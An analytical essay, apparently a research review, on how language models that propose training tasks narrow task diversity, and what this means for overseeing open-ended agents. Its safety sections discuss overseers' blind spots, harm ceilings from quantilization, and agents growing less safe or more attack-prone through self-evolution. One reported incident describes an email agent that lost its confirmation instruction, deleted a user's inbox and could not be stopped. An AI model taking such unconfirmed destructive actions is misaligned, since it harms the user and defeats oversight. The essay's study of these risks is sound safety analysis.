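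Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. Proposing tasks is probably closer to writing stories, where there is no single right answer. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model rated the later stories above the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The wording became more varied as the meanings converged, so a measure based on wording would have shown an increase in diversity.

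A prompt's format can narrow output further. Chat models are trained on conversations in a template that marks who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same instructions in the full template and as bare text. Bare text produced more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. In one test, they requested 1,024 random news headlines. The bare instruction produced headlines on sports, health and politics, among other topics, while those produced with the template were overwhelmingly about science.

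Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" were enough to reduce variety substantially. The effect persisted at high temperature settings, which make the model's choices more random. The five models were small, but Yun and colleagues found the same gap across several sizes of a newer model, Qwen3. Companies' chat services add a template automatically, so a proposer that runs through one of them can't avoid this effect by using a bare prompt.

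### Why another model may not help

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that switching models or rotating several would help when one model keeps returning to the same families. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They then measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity if their training overlaps.

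These figures need a better baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that addressed the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The least similar models in Jiang and colleagues' study scored about the same. Some convergence remains, however. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, while ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt did so about two to three times as often. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper that their random reference pairs are not a matched baseline.

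Counting the ideas gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. In answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, the figure was 90.2%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case.

People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. If the habit is human, that would weaken the case that the models have collapsed, but an agent's tasks would be just as narrow.

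In Yu and colleagues' results, by contrast, the models proposed markedly different queries. Unlike a request for a metaphor about time, a request for any query leaves the subject open, and different models may choose different subjects. A prompt for a robot's next task leaves the subject partly open, so switching models could help more there than the metaphor results suggest.

### Why a curriculum might behave differently

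Of these studies, only Dineen and colleagues' self-play runs follow a learner through a curriculum. Most of the others measure answers to fixed prompts. A learning agent gives the system information that a fixed prompt doesn't, such as which tasks the agent can do and which are still too hard.

Such feedback could counteract even a strong prior. Suppose that the agent has mastered obstacle courses and ball games, the two largest families in the worked example, and the system now rejects both because they offer no learning progress. Box pushing then makes up 90% of the tasks the agent trains on and fetching 10%, although only one in 146 proposals is a fetching task. Learning would continue, but the proposer would have to write about 15 tasks for each one the system keeps.

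For this to work, the system must recognize a reworded obstacle course as an obstacle course. It also can't select a family that the proposer never suggests or can't program. Feedback can even narrow the tasks. Karouzos and colleagues found that RL-Zero models rewarded for passing code tests kept 88% of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with 99% for a model rewarded for following instructions. Dineen and colleagues' proposer collapsed even though it received feedback from a solver.

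Defenders of these systems can also point out that training doesn't have to make models less varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent model answers to the same question match, and divided this by the rate for human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. In the worked example, squaring the probabilities gives a ratio of 1.46 relative to the original distribution. On three social surveys, three of the four small models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. Further training on human answers moved the ratios toward 1, both from above and from below.

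This remedy requires a set of human answers to imitate, but an open-ended system is supposed to go beyond any set that people have collected. Unless its context or feedback changed, even a model that matched human tasks perfectly would keep drawing tasks from a fixed distribution and fail the novelty condition.

Prompts can also bring out less common answers. *Verbalized Sampling*, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), proposes that the model list several answers with a probability for each and that the system draw from that list. Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler changes, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Their strongest prompts clearly reduced the most common idea's share, from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this increase was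 not statistically significant, so the prompts may not have added new ideas.

### What would settle the disagreement

The agent's scores could plateau even if its tasks had not become too narrow. Yu and colleagues describe two mathematics models whose average scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of self-training. Further rounds brought little or no gain. They suggest that errors in the models' self-generated answers caused the plateau.

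To show that narrowing had halted learning, researchers would need a long run with task families defined in advance by the skills they require. The number of families tried would have to level off while others that the agent could learn remained untried. Researchers could test this by adding some of the missing families by hand. If the agent learned them and then succeeded at tasks it previously could not do, the proposer's choices had been limiting its learning. If it could not learn them, the limit might instead lie in the agent or the simulator. Repeating the run with other models would show whether they miss the same families.

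If the opposing view is right, rare task families will become more common as the agent masters the usual ones, and new families will keep appearing. To test whether feedback is responsible, researchers could run a second copy of the system with the agent's success rates shuffled between tasks. If feedback corrects the prior, the original should broaden its range of tasks while the copy stays narrow. If both broaden equally, the variety comes from the model or the archive.

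## Two opposed views on safety: fewer surprises or unseen hazards

If a language model keeps choosing obstacle courses for a robot's training, the people responsible for the robot can roughly predict what it will do there. On one view, this makes the robot safer, even if it learns less. On the opposing view, those people don't know how the robot would behave elsewhere, and they may find out only after they have put it to work.

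### The case for an agent that is easy to foresee

Overseers who expect obstacle courses and ball games can think through how each might go wrong before the agent attempts one. Engineers have built robots for similar tasks, so overseers can also compare the agent's falls and collisions with a long record of past attempts, which doesn't exist for a task nobody has tried.

Familiar tasks also take less work to review. An overseer who reads 300 randomly chosen tasks from one family and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of that family is harmful. Repeating this for every family takes 1,200 reviews if there are four families and 30,000 if there are a hundred. A sample of 300 from the whole mixture would bound the overall rate of harmful tasks equally well in either case, but it might not include any tasks from a rare family. If separate runs converge on the same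 families, overseers can also apply what they learn from one run to the others.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, supply the premise of this argument. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires a system's outputs to keep getting harder to predict, and infer from it that people can't tell in advance whether such a system will stay safe. For example, a system that makes scientific discoveries might produce many harmless results and then one that helps someone build a biological weapon.

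In their formal version, every output A has a harm h(A) of zero or more. The estimated risk of a future output is the harm an observer expects, given what they have seen so far. An output counts as acceptably safe if that risk is below a chosen threshold. Certification fails over time if one output passes and a later one's risk exceeds the threshold.

Sheth and colleagues list seven risks, starting with unpredictability. The others include weak control over the search, misalignment, and outcomes that nobody can trace or reproduce. They don't rank unpredictability as the central risk, but they cite "inherent unpredictability" as a main reason for dedicated safety research.

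They also never say that a language model's narrow taste makes an agent safer, though parts of their paper support that inference. They argue that a system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. They suggest keeping exploration close to behavior already known to be safe, and limiting how much each output may differ from the last. But they also list "narrowly repetitive" output among the ways a model of interestingness can fail.

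The limits they recommend differ from narrowing because designers would choose them for safety. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, had earlier described a problem that calls for such deliberate limits. They called it selective discovery, where the search has to find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. In one proposed benchmark, the researchers give the algorithm a list of regions it must avoid. A proposer that has merely narrowed has no such list. It favors topics people often write about, which include explosives and breaking into computers.

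### A ceiling on expected harm

Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers gives the first view a mathematical form. She presented it at a 2016 workshop while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from, for example, the top tenth. An ordinary maximizer would take the highest-scoring action, however bizarre.

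Sampling from the top tenth of the base distribution makes no action more than ten times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times.

Taylor wrote about actions, but the same reasoning extends to tasks. Let pᵢ be the share of task family i in a reference distribution, qᵢ its share among the tasks the proposer chooses, and hᵢ the expected harm from a task in that family. The reference distribution has expected harm c = Σ pᵢhᵢ. If no family is chosen more than k times as often as in the reference, so that qᵢ ≤ k·pᵢ for every i, then

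Σ qᵢhᵢ ≤ k · Σ pᵢhᵢ = kc.

The four families from the earlier example have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Raters' preference for familiar text can have the effect of squaring these shares and rescaling them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007. Only obstacle courses become more common. Their share grows by a factor of 0.685/0.50, so k is about 1.37. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from any system.

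If the reference tasks caused 20 accidents per 1,000, the sharpened mix would cause at most about 27, which would happen if obstacle courses caused all the accidents. If fetching tasks caused them all, the sharpened mix would cause about 3. The formula therefore guarantees only that narrowing won't raise the accident rate much. To show that narrowing reduces harm, its defenders would also have to show that the dangerous tasks are mostly in the rare families.

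The ceiling also depends on which families the system settles on. k is 2 if all its tasks end up in obstacle courses and 20 if they all end up in fetching. A quantilizer's designers set k by choosing how large a top fraction to use, but when a proposer narrows by itself, k has to be measured.

That measurement needs a reference distribution whose harm people already know. A model's own pretraining distribution is a poor choice, because nobody has watched agents carry out a random sample of it. Human choices are a better reference, but models' choices can differ from them considerably. For the research ideas in Chen and colleagues' study, where every model favored connecting separate lines of work, k relative to people would be at least 3.9 for every model and 5.3 for the most extreme.

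### What the ceiling rests on

The proof works only if harm is zero or more for every task. If some tasks prevent harm, a low average can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose each obstacle course does 1 unit of harm, and each fetching task prevents 9 because it teaches the robot to move gently around people. The original mix has an average harm of 0.05. The sharpened mix, which has hardly any fetching tasks, has an average of 0.62, more than twelve times as much, even though k is still 1.37.

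The essay *When to use quantilization* discusses this condition for actions. If an action's unmeasured effects could be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer's losses have no limit, and only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee. The essay also assumes that the people who supply the examples don't often cause the harm in question themselves. MIRI's summary similarly warns that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

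The ceiling applies to one choice at a time, but an agent in training attempts thousands of tasks. If each task does its harm separately, the total is still at most 1.37 times the reference total. Some harm might instead come from a combination of tasks. For example, ten obstacle courses in a row might teach a robot to climb the barrier that keeps it away from people. A given run of ten tasks consists entirely of obstacle courses about once in 1,000 tries with the original shares and about once in 44 with the sharpened shares. This is an increase by a factor of about 23, which is 1.37 to the tenth power.

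MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games as a known limitation of ordinary quantilizers. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it generalizes a version that assumes independent costs. An open-ended learner violates that assumption almost by design, since it starts each new task with skills from earlier ones.

The argument also assumes that a task's harm depends only on the task, not on the agent's capability. A robot that can barely walk will do little damage in a ball game, while a fast, strong one might injure someone in the same game. If greater capability doubles the harm from every task, the ceiling doubles too, but k does not reflect the increase.

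### The case from what overseers never see

People learn how an agent behaves mainly by watching it work. If the proposer never writes a task in which a person walks in front of the robot, the overseers have no evidence about whether the robot would stop. Their estimate of its safety could be badly wrong for that situation even if it is accurate for every task on record.

Using several models may not reveal the hazards that one model misses if the models share a prior. Suppose the model that proposes tasks seldom includes bystanders, and a similar model writes the success check for pushing a box. The check tests only whether the box reached its target, so it records a success even if the robot knocks over a bystander on the way.

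Suppose three models each overlook one kind of hazard in ten, and any one of them can flag a hazard alone. All three would miss the same hazard one time in 1,000 if their omissions were independent, but one time in ten if their omissions were identical. This comparison applies only to models that can make up for each other's omissions. A judge that only accepts or rejects tasks can't make up for a proposer's omissions, however different its prior.

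Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, describe a more general form of the problem. They model a group of agents that repeatedly generates text, filters it, and trains on what remains, without outside correction. Kinds of text that are missing from a round's sample give the agents no direct signal in that round. Wang and colleagues argue that the resulting "statistical blind spots" lead to an irreversible loss of safety. On this account, narrowing could cause bad behavior as well as hide it from overseers, because the agents lose good habits that they no longer practice.

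One part of their proof shows that the agents' information about human safety standards can't increase from one round to the next, but it could stay constant rather than decline. Any decline would have to come from the neglected kinds of text. The proof requires complete isolation, so it doesn't cover a system in which people review tasks and correct the agent.

Overseers can miss a hazard even without any such loss. Suppose the hazard appears in 1 of every 1,000 tasks the agent will face in deployment, but in only 1 of every 100,000 tasks the proposer writes. If each task contains the hazard independently with probability p, the chance of meeting it at least once in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The figures below are again illustrative.

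| | Proposals match deployment | Proposals underrepresent the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals with the hazard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that it appears in 10,000 proposals | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Proposals needed for a 95% chance | about 3,000 | about 300,000 |

In deployment, the agent would meet the hazard about ten times in every 10,000 tasks, even if it appeared in none of 10,000 proposed tasks. An overseer would find that sample reassuring and could correctly say, with 95% confidence, that the hazard occurs in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 proposals.

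A hundredfold gap isn't extreme for something so rare. If a family with a share of 1 in 1,000 joined the four in the example above, squaring would reduce its share to about 1 in 365,000, and 10,000 proposals would have a 2.7% chance of including it.

One objection to this calculation is that overseers can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They used the ten riskiest queries in a small set to fit a trend for how the highest risk grows with the number of queries. They then used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances and similar misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

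An overseer could look for near misses in an agent's tasks in the same way. But Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they note that a difference between the two is a separate reason tests miss failures. A narrowed proposer would create such a difference, so an overseer might learn little from near misses on obstacle courses about how the agent would treat a bystander.

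### One inequality read in both directions

The first view is about harm while the agent learns on the tasks the proposer chose. The second is about what overseers know of the agent's behavior on other tasks. A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other, as the same four families show. Suppose deployment has the original mix of tasks and training has the sharpened mix.

| Family | Share in deployment | Share in training | Training ÷ deployment | Deployment ÷ training |
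|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle courses | 0.50 | 0.685 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| Ball games | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Box pushing | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Fetching objects | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 7.3 |

The largest number in the fourth column limits harm during training. The largest in the fifth limits how much worse deployment can be: by the same inequality as before, with the two distributions swapped, expected harm in deployment could be up to 7.3 times that in training. For the hazard in the previous example, the factor is at least 100, and if a family is missing from training, the factor has no upper limit. Sharpening can therefore add at most 37% to the harm done during learning, while making the training record a much weaker guide to harm in deployment.

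Sheth and colleagues also measure safety differently from Wang and colleagues. Sheth and colleagues start from the harm that outputs do, while Wang and colleagues measure how far the system's outputs have moved from an ideal human distribution, with a formula that penalizes anything the system neglects. Suppose the original four shares were the ideal and every task was harmless. Squaring the shares would still increase Wang and colleagues' divergence from 0 to 0.13, and dropping the fetching tasks would make it infinite. A harmless but narrow system therefore counts as less safe by definition, so the measure assumes the second view.

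How much surprises and unseen hazards matter depends on where the agent learns. In a simulated system such as OMNI-EPIC, a robot's fall hurts nobody, so narrowing prevents very little direct harm, and the overseers would still lose information about the task families it leaves out. An agent that learns on a live computer network or among people can do real damage while it learns, so the argument for fewer surprises is stronger there.

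Even there, designers can limit harm without restricting the choice of tasks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an existing policy in reserve. While exploring, the agent pessimistically estimates the harm so far plus the future harm if the reserve policy took over. It hands over control permanently before that total can exceed a set limit, which keeps the expected harm of the whole attempt within the limit. Sheth and colleagues suggest simpler measures, such as sandboxes and limits on actions with real-world consequences. These methods could let an agent try unfamiliar tasks under restrictions, so overseers would learn something about those tasks. But they need a trustworthy reserve policy or sandbox, and a narrow range of tasks is easier to prepare for.

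### Whether deployment stays among the familiar tasks

The two views do conflict over what happens after training. If the agent only works on the task families it trained on, in similar proportions, the missing families hardly matter. A company could try to ensure this by rejecting all other requests. But that would make the agent a specialist, and people usually build open-ended learners to handle what their designers didn't plan for. Customers' requests may also differ from the tasks the proposer tends to choose.

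Even a small share of unfamiliar tasks can account for most of an agent's accident risk. Suppose that 98% of its tasks come from familiar families, where one in 1,000 causes an accident, and that nobody knows the rate for the other 2%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from about 1 to 21 accidents per 1,000 tasks, depending on the rate for that 2%.

The setting can also change while the task family stays the same. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from moving agents out of simulation. Because running such a search in the real world was too expensive, designers would have to train agents in simulators that get some of the physics wrong. They proposed an inexpensive way to study this problem, in which researchers train agents in a rough simulation and then test them in a more accurate one. If a robot crossed bridges safely in the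 first but fell in the second, it would show that the familiarity of the task family had given researchers false confidence.

### Whether a familiar task means familiar behavior

The first view also depends on the agent continuing to behave as it did when overseers last checked it. Sheth and colleagues recount a reported incident with OpenClaw, an AI agent handling a user's email. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. As the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Sorting email is among the most familiar office tasks, but the hazard lay in the agent's memory, where a reviewer reading a list of tasks would not have seen it.

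Learning itself can have a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe as they accumulated experience, even from only benign tasks. The main cause was experience focused on carrying out tasks, and stronger signals of this kind led to more unsafe behavior. Harmless tasks could thus teach an agent to carry out tasks it should refuse. The experiments covered up to 800 steps, so they don't show whether the decline levels off later.

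*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe completions on the RiOSWorld safety test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, a factor of 1.4, for SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. That factor is about equal to the whole allowance for sharpening in the four-family example. If harm per task grew by the same factor, the ceiling would rise from 1.37 to 1.92 times the reference level with no further change in the mix of tasks. The survey also reports that benign experience made agents more vulnerable to attacks on later high-risk tasks.

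*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that "adaptation itself becomes a source of safety change". This contradicts the assumption that harm depends only on the task, but it doesn't show that narrow training is worse than broad training. An agent that practiced a wide range of benign tasks might also learn to value completing tasks over refusing them. A defender of the first view could add that a short list of task families is easy to retest, so overseers could check the agent every week and notice a decline early.

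That defense depends on repeated testing. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked an agent's safety through a long period of self-directed learning. Researchers could build one by saving copies of an agent at regular intervals and testing each copy on the same two sets of tasks, one from families the agent had practiced and one from families its proposer had neglected. If the rate of unsafe behavior stayed flat on the practiced families but rose on the neglected ones, safe behavior on familiar tasks would not reveal the growing hazard elsewhere, much as the second view predicts. If the rate rose on both, even the practiced families would need constant review. If it stayed flat on both, overseers could rely on the first view's ceiling with more confidence, at least for agents and periods like those tested.

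## What language models propose before any training as proposers

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use released language models with no further training in proposing good tasks, so any tendency to favor certain kinds of task must come from the models' original training or from the prompt. Self-play systems start from the same kind of model and then train it further. Any narrowness already in the model carries over, and if there is none, any later narrowing must come from the rewards.

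Researchers have measured such habits most thoroughly for research ideas. Proposing a research idea resembles proposing an agent's next task, because the model reads a record of earlier work and must pick something new and feasible, as OMNI-EPIC's proposer does with its archive. But a research idea doesn't have to run in a simulator, and the model is never told which ideas were too easy or too hard for a learner. Research ideas are therefore better evidence of what a model tries first than of which tasks a long curriculum would lead to.

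### Ideas written from the same papers

Chen and colleagues collected 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. A language model extracted each paper's main idea and rewrote it as a motivation and a method. It also identified the earlier papers that had most directly shaped the idea, about six on average. The nine models received only the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each wrote one idea in the same format. People and models start from the same reading, so a difference between their ideas is unlikely to come from the choice of topic alone.

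The researchers classified every idea in two ways, using seven categories for each. The first is why the work is needed: a contradiction, a missing explanation, an unrealistic scope, a lack of evidence, disconnected lines of work, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. The second is what the work would do: unify earlier approaches, extend their scope, make them more robust, derive something formally, or measure, build, or optimize something.

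| | Human ideas | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: unify earlier approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalized entropy of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalized entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |
| Total variation distance from human motivations | – | 0.348–0.521 |
| Total variation distance from human methods | – | 0.211–0.391 |

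The entropies for motivations correspond to about 6.1 effective kinds for people and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models. Chen and colleagues also give full counts for two of the nine models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Connecting separate work and supplying a missing explanation together account for about four-fifths of each model's motivations. Both models still use all seven kinds on the list, and Qwen3-8B's rarest, the contradiction, appears 121 times.

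The same two models also had ideas similar to each other's. When they worked from the same papers, the embeddings of their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83, while their similarity to the human idea was 0.72 for Qwen3-8B and 0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both tended to propose integrating things. When each idea was summarized in one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb for 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of the human ideas, while "replace" was the main verb for 0.9% of the models' ideas and 9.1% of the human ideas.

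Longer reasoning made the concentration worse in the only two models compared. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas based on a need to connect separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and its effective number of motivations fell from 3.6 to 2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share rose from 52.2% to 59.1%. The comparison gives no evidence that more time to think leads a model to replace its first idea with a less typical one.

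The prompt might have caused some of this, since it described the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas", so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more neutral wording. The share of connecting motivations fell to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the word "synthesizing" did not cause most of the gap. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers didn't close the gap either. But every version of the task gives the model several papers and asks for one idea, and joining the papers is an obvious response. A version with only one earlier paper would show how much of the tendency depends on this setup.

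GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels. On 150 papers, its agreement with two of the researchers, corrected for chance, averaged 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, where 1 is perfect. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the two researchers saw the model's labels before judging them and had used the same papers to refine the categories. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the nine models, but its labels don't seem to have been biased in its favor, since they placed its motivations second furthest from the human ones.

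The size of the gap depends on the field. In machine learning, 58.7% to 82.3% of the model ideas aimed to connect separate work, depending on the model, compared with 14.0% of the human ideas. In the natural sciences, the range was 24.3% to 54.2%, compared with 10.2%. The tasks an agent chooses might shift in the same direction, but these percentages will not carry over to them.

### What published papers leave out

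A published paper reports an idea that its authors chose over others, made work and persuaded reviewers to accept, while a model's idea in this study is a first attempt. People may also often think of connecting two lines of work and then drop the idea because it seems too obvious or because it fails.

This selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. Suppose 47.1% of people's first ideas aimed to connect separate work, the same share as for the model that did so least. Only 12.1% of published ideas do, so such ideas would have to be published at less than a sixth of the rate of other ideas. Selection that strong seems unlikely, though weaker selection could explain part of the gap. Asking researchers to write down their first idea after reading the same six abstracts would give a fairer comparison.

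People also draw on things that abstracts don't contain, such as failed experiments and conversations with colleagues. The study therefore shows how models differ from the whole scientific process, including its extensive filtering, and only indirectly how they differ from a person proposing something on the spot. An open-ended learning system also filters proposals, so the raw proposals could be more concentrated than the tasks that reach the agent.

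### When the model also picks the topic

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the reading list largely determined the topic. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let agents find their own reading. Agents built on six models searched the literature of four areas of AI research, as it stood at the end of 2025, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these proposals with papers that people published in 2026.

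A judge model separately compared the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan in the proposals and papers. The human level is the degree to which human papers match one another. On average, the agents reached 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because someone writing in the summer of 2026 could respond to papers from that spring and the agents could not.

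Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents pursue the same directions as people but seldom arrive at the same concrete approaches. In the study's most direct test, however, the agents came close to the human range of directions only when assigned a topic. The test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the area of automated research. Each group of agents wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, and the researchers counted the different tasks and methods each group worked on.

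| Source of the ideas | Tasks | Methods | Task–method pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents told only the area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents shown the area's common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with a topic and access to other agents' work | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

The agents that knew only the area come closest to showing a model's unaided preference, and they worked on 36 tasks, while people worked on 200. Showing the agents which tasks were common, and how common, barely changed that number. Assigning them topics did increase it, but the topics came from the existing literature, so the added breadth came from outside the model. The count covers one model in one area, so it is evidence of narrowing by that model but not of homogenization across models.

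The agents in the last row chose differently from people, but not more narrowly. They combined tasks and methods in more ways than people did, yet covered only about half of the human combinations, weighted by how often people used each.

One of the researchers' examples concerns language models made up of many "expert" subnetworks. These models run slowly when the computer has to fetch an expert that isn't already in fast memory. A human-written paper retrained the part of the network that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B instead left the network unchanged and added a system to predict which experts it would need. Another agent built on the same model did propose retraining the selector, so the model was capable of proposing the human approach.

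To test whether proposals with no human counterpart were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers score 192 documents without telling them which ones humans had written. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected success averaged 47 for the agents' unmatched proposals and 72 for the unmatched human papers. In matched pairs, the agents' proposals averaged 54 and the human papers 69. The agents' unusual proposals thus looked less promising than their familiar ones, which fits the view that narrowing filters out weak tasks. But reviewers recognized 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their scores. They also couldn't score directions that the agents never proposed.

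A smaller study found milder homogenization. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 researchers, eight each from efficient AI, medical AI and video understanding. For each one, they gave Claude Haiku the person's biography and paper titles and asked for one research direction. They counted two directions as repeats if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.8. The directions fell into 22 distinct groups, and only four researchers received a repeated direction.

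That threshold catches near-copies but can miss a shared theme. The four repeated directions formed two separate pairs, but both were about measuring uncertainty when analyzing clinical images, so sorting by theme would put all four in one group. If all four came from the medical researchers, as the subject suggests, half of those researchers received the same theme. The pilot also has no human baseline, and with only one direction per person, it can't show what the model would suggest on later requests.

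The three studies are compatible if a model's context changes the subject of its proposals but not the kind of proposal it makes. Claude Haiku received 24 different profiles and wrote mostly different directions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the same short description each time and kept returning to a few tasks. Chen and colleagues' models received thousands of different reading lists and kept proposing to connect things.

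If the same holds for an agent's tasks, fresh examples from an archive would change the objects and settings in new tasks more readily than the skills those tasks require. OMNI-EPIC's cluster of fetch-and-return tasks fits this pattern, although nobody has tested whether the proposer's prior produced it.

### Tasks for robots and small programs

Fewer studies directly measure the tasks that prompted models propose. *ReGen* (2025) describes a method of building robot simulations that starts with a robot's behavior and works backward to a scene that could explain it. The paper compares these scenes with ones that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote when simply asked for them. The comparison varied the temperature and a related setting that controls how many unlikely words the model may choose from. ReGen's scenes were more varied than those from every alternative, as measured by embedding similarity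 and Self-BLEU.

This suggests that a model can produce more variety than it does when asked directly, and that making its word choices more random doesn't bring out all of it. But the developers were testing their own system, and rewording alone can improve both text-based scores.

Other work on robot simulation has the same difficulty. *RoboGen* (2023), an earlier system that generates robot tasks, scores the variety of its task descriptions and starting-scene images, but its developers judged the variety of the robot's actions only by looking at examples. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (2024) cautions that variety in the descriptions doesn't show that the learning experience is varied. It adds a second measure, based on the prediction errors of a model trained on recorded movements from the generated tasks. This measure comes closer to counting task families, because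 two differently worded tasks that produce the same movements would no longer look different.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) observed an agent that wrote and then carried out its own tasks. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could run code, read and write files, and keep notes between runs. Over repeated runs without human input, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nearly all are standard beginners' exercises. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to the model's training data, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how common the exercises are in that data.

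Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task again. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to record each task with what it did and how it turned out. Occasional user requests for something more novel also helped, but only briefly, because the agent didn't save the requests. An archive like OMNI-EPIC's would prevent these record-keeping failures, but it wouldn't stop the agent from proposing new tasks of the same kind, such as moving from prime numbers to perfect numbers. The evidence is a list of examples from one small model, with no count of how often each kind of task came up.

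### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, didn't require agents to propose a task. He told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle by writing a note to itself that opened the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run programs.

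Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set up a project and worked through it. For example, o3 designed a variant of an algorithm inspired by ant colonies and looked for bugs in its own code. In four, the agent ran experiments on itself, such as predicting its own next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three runs of Opus were philosophical. Grok was the only model to show all three patterns.

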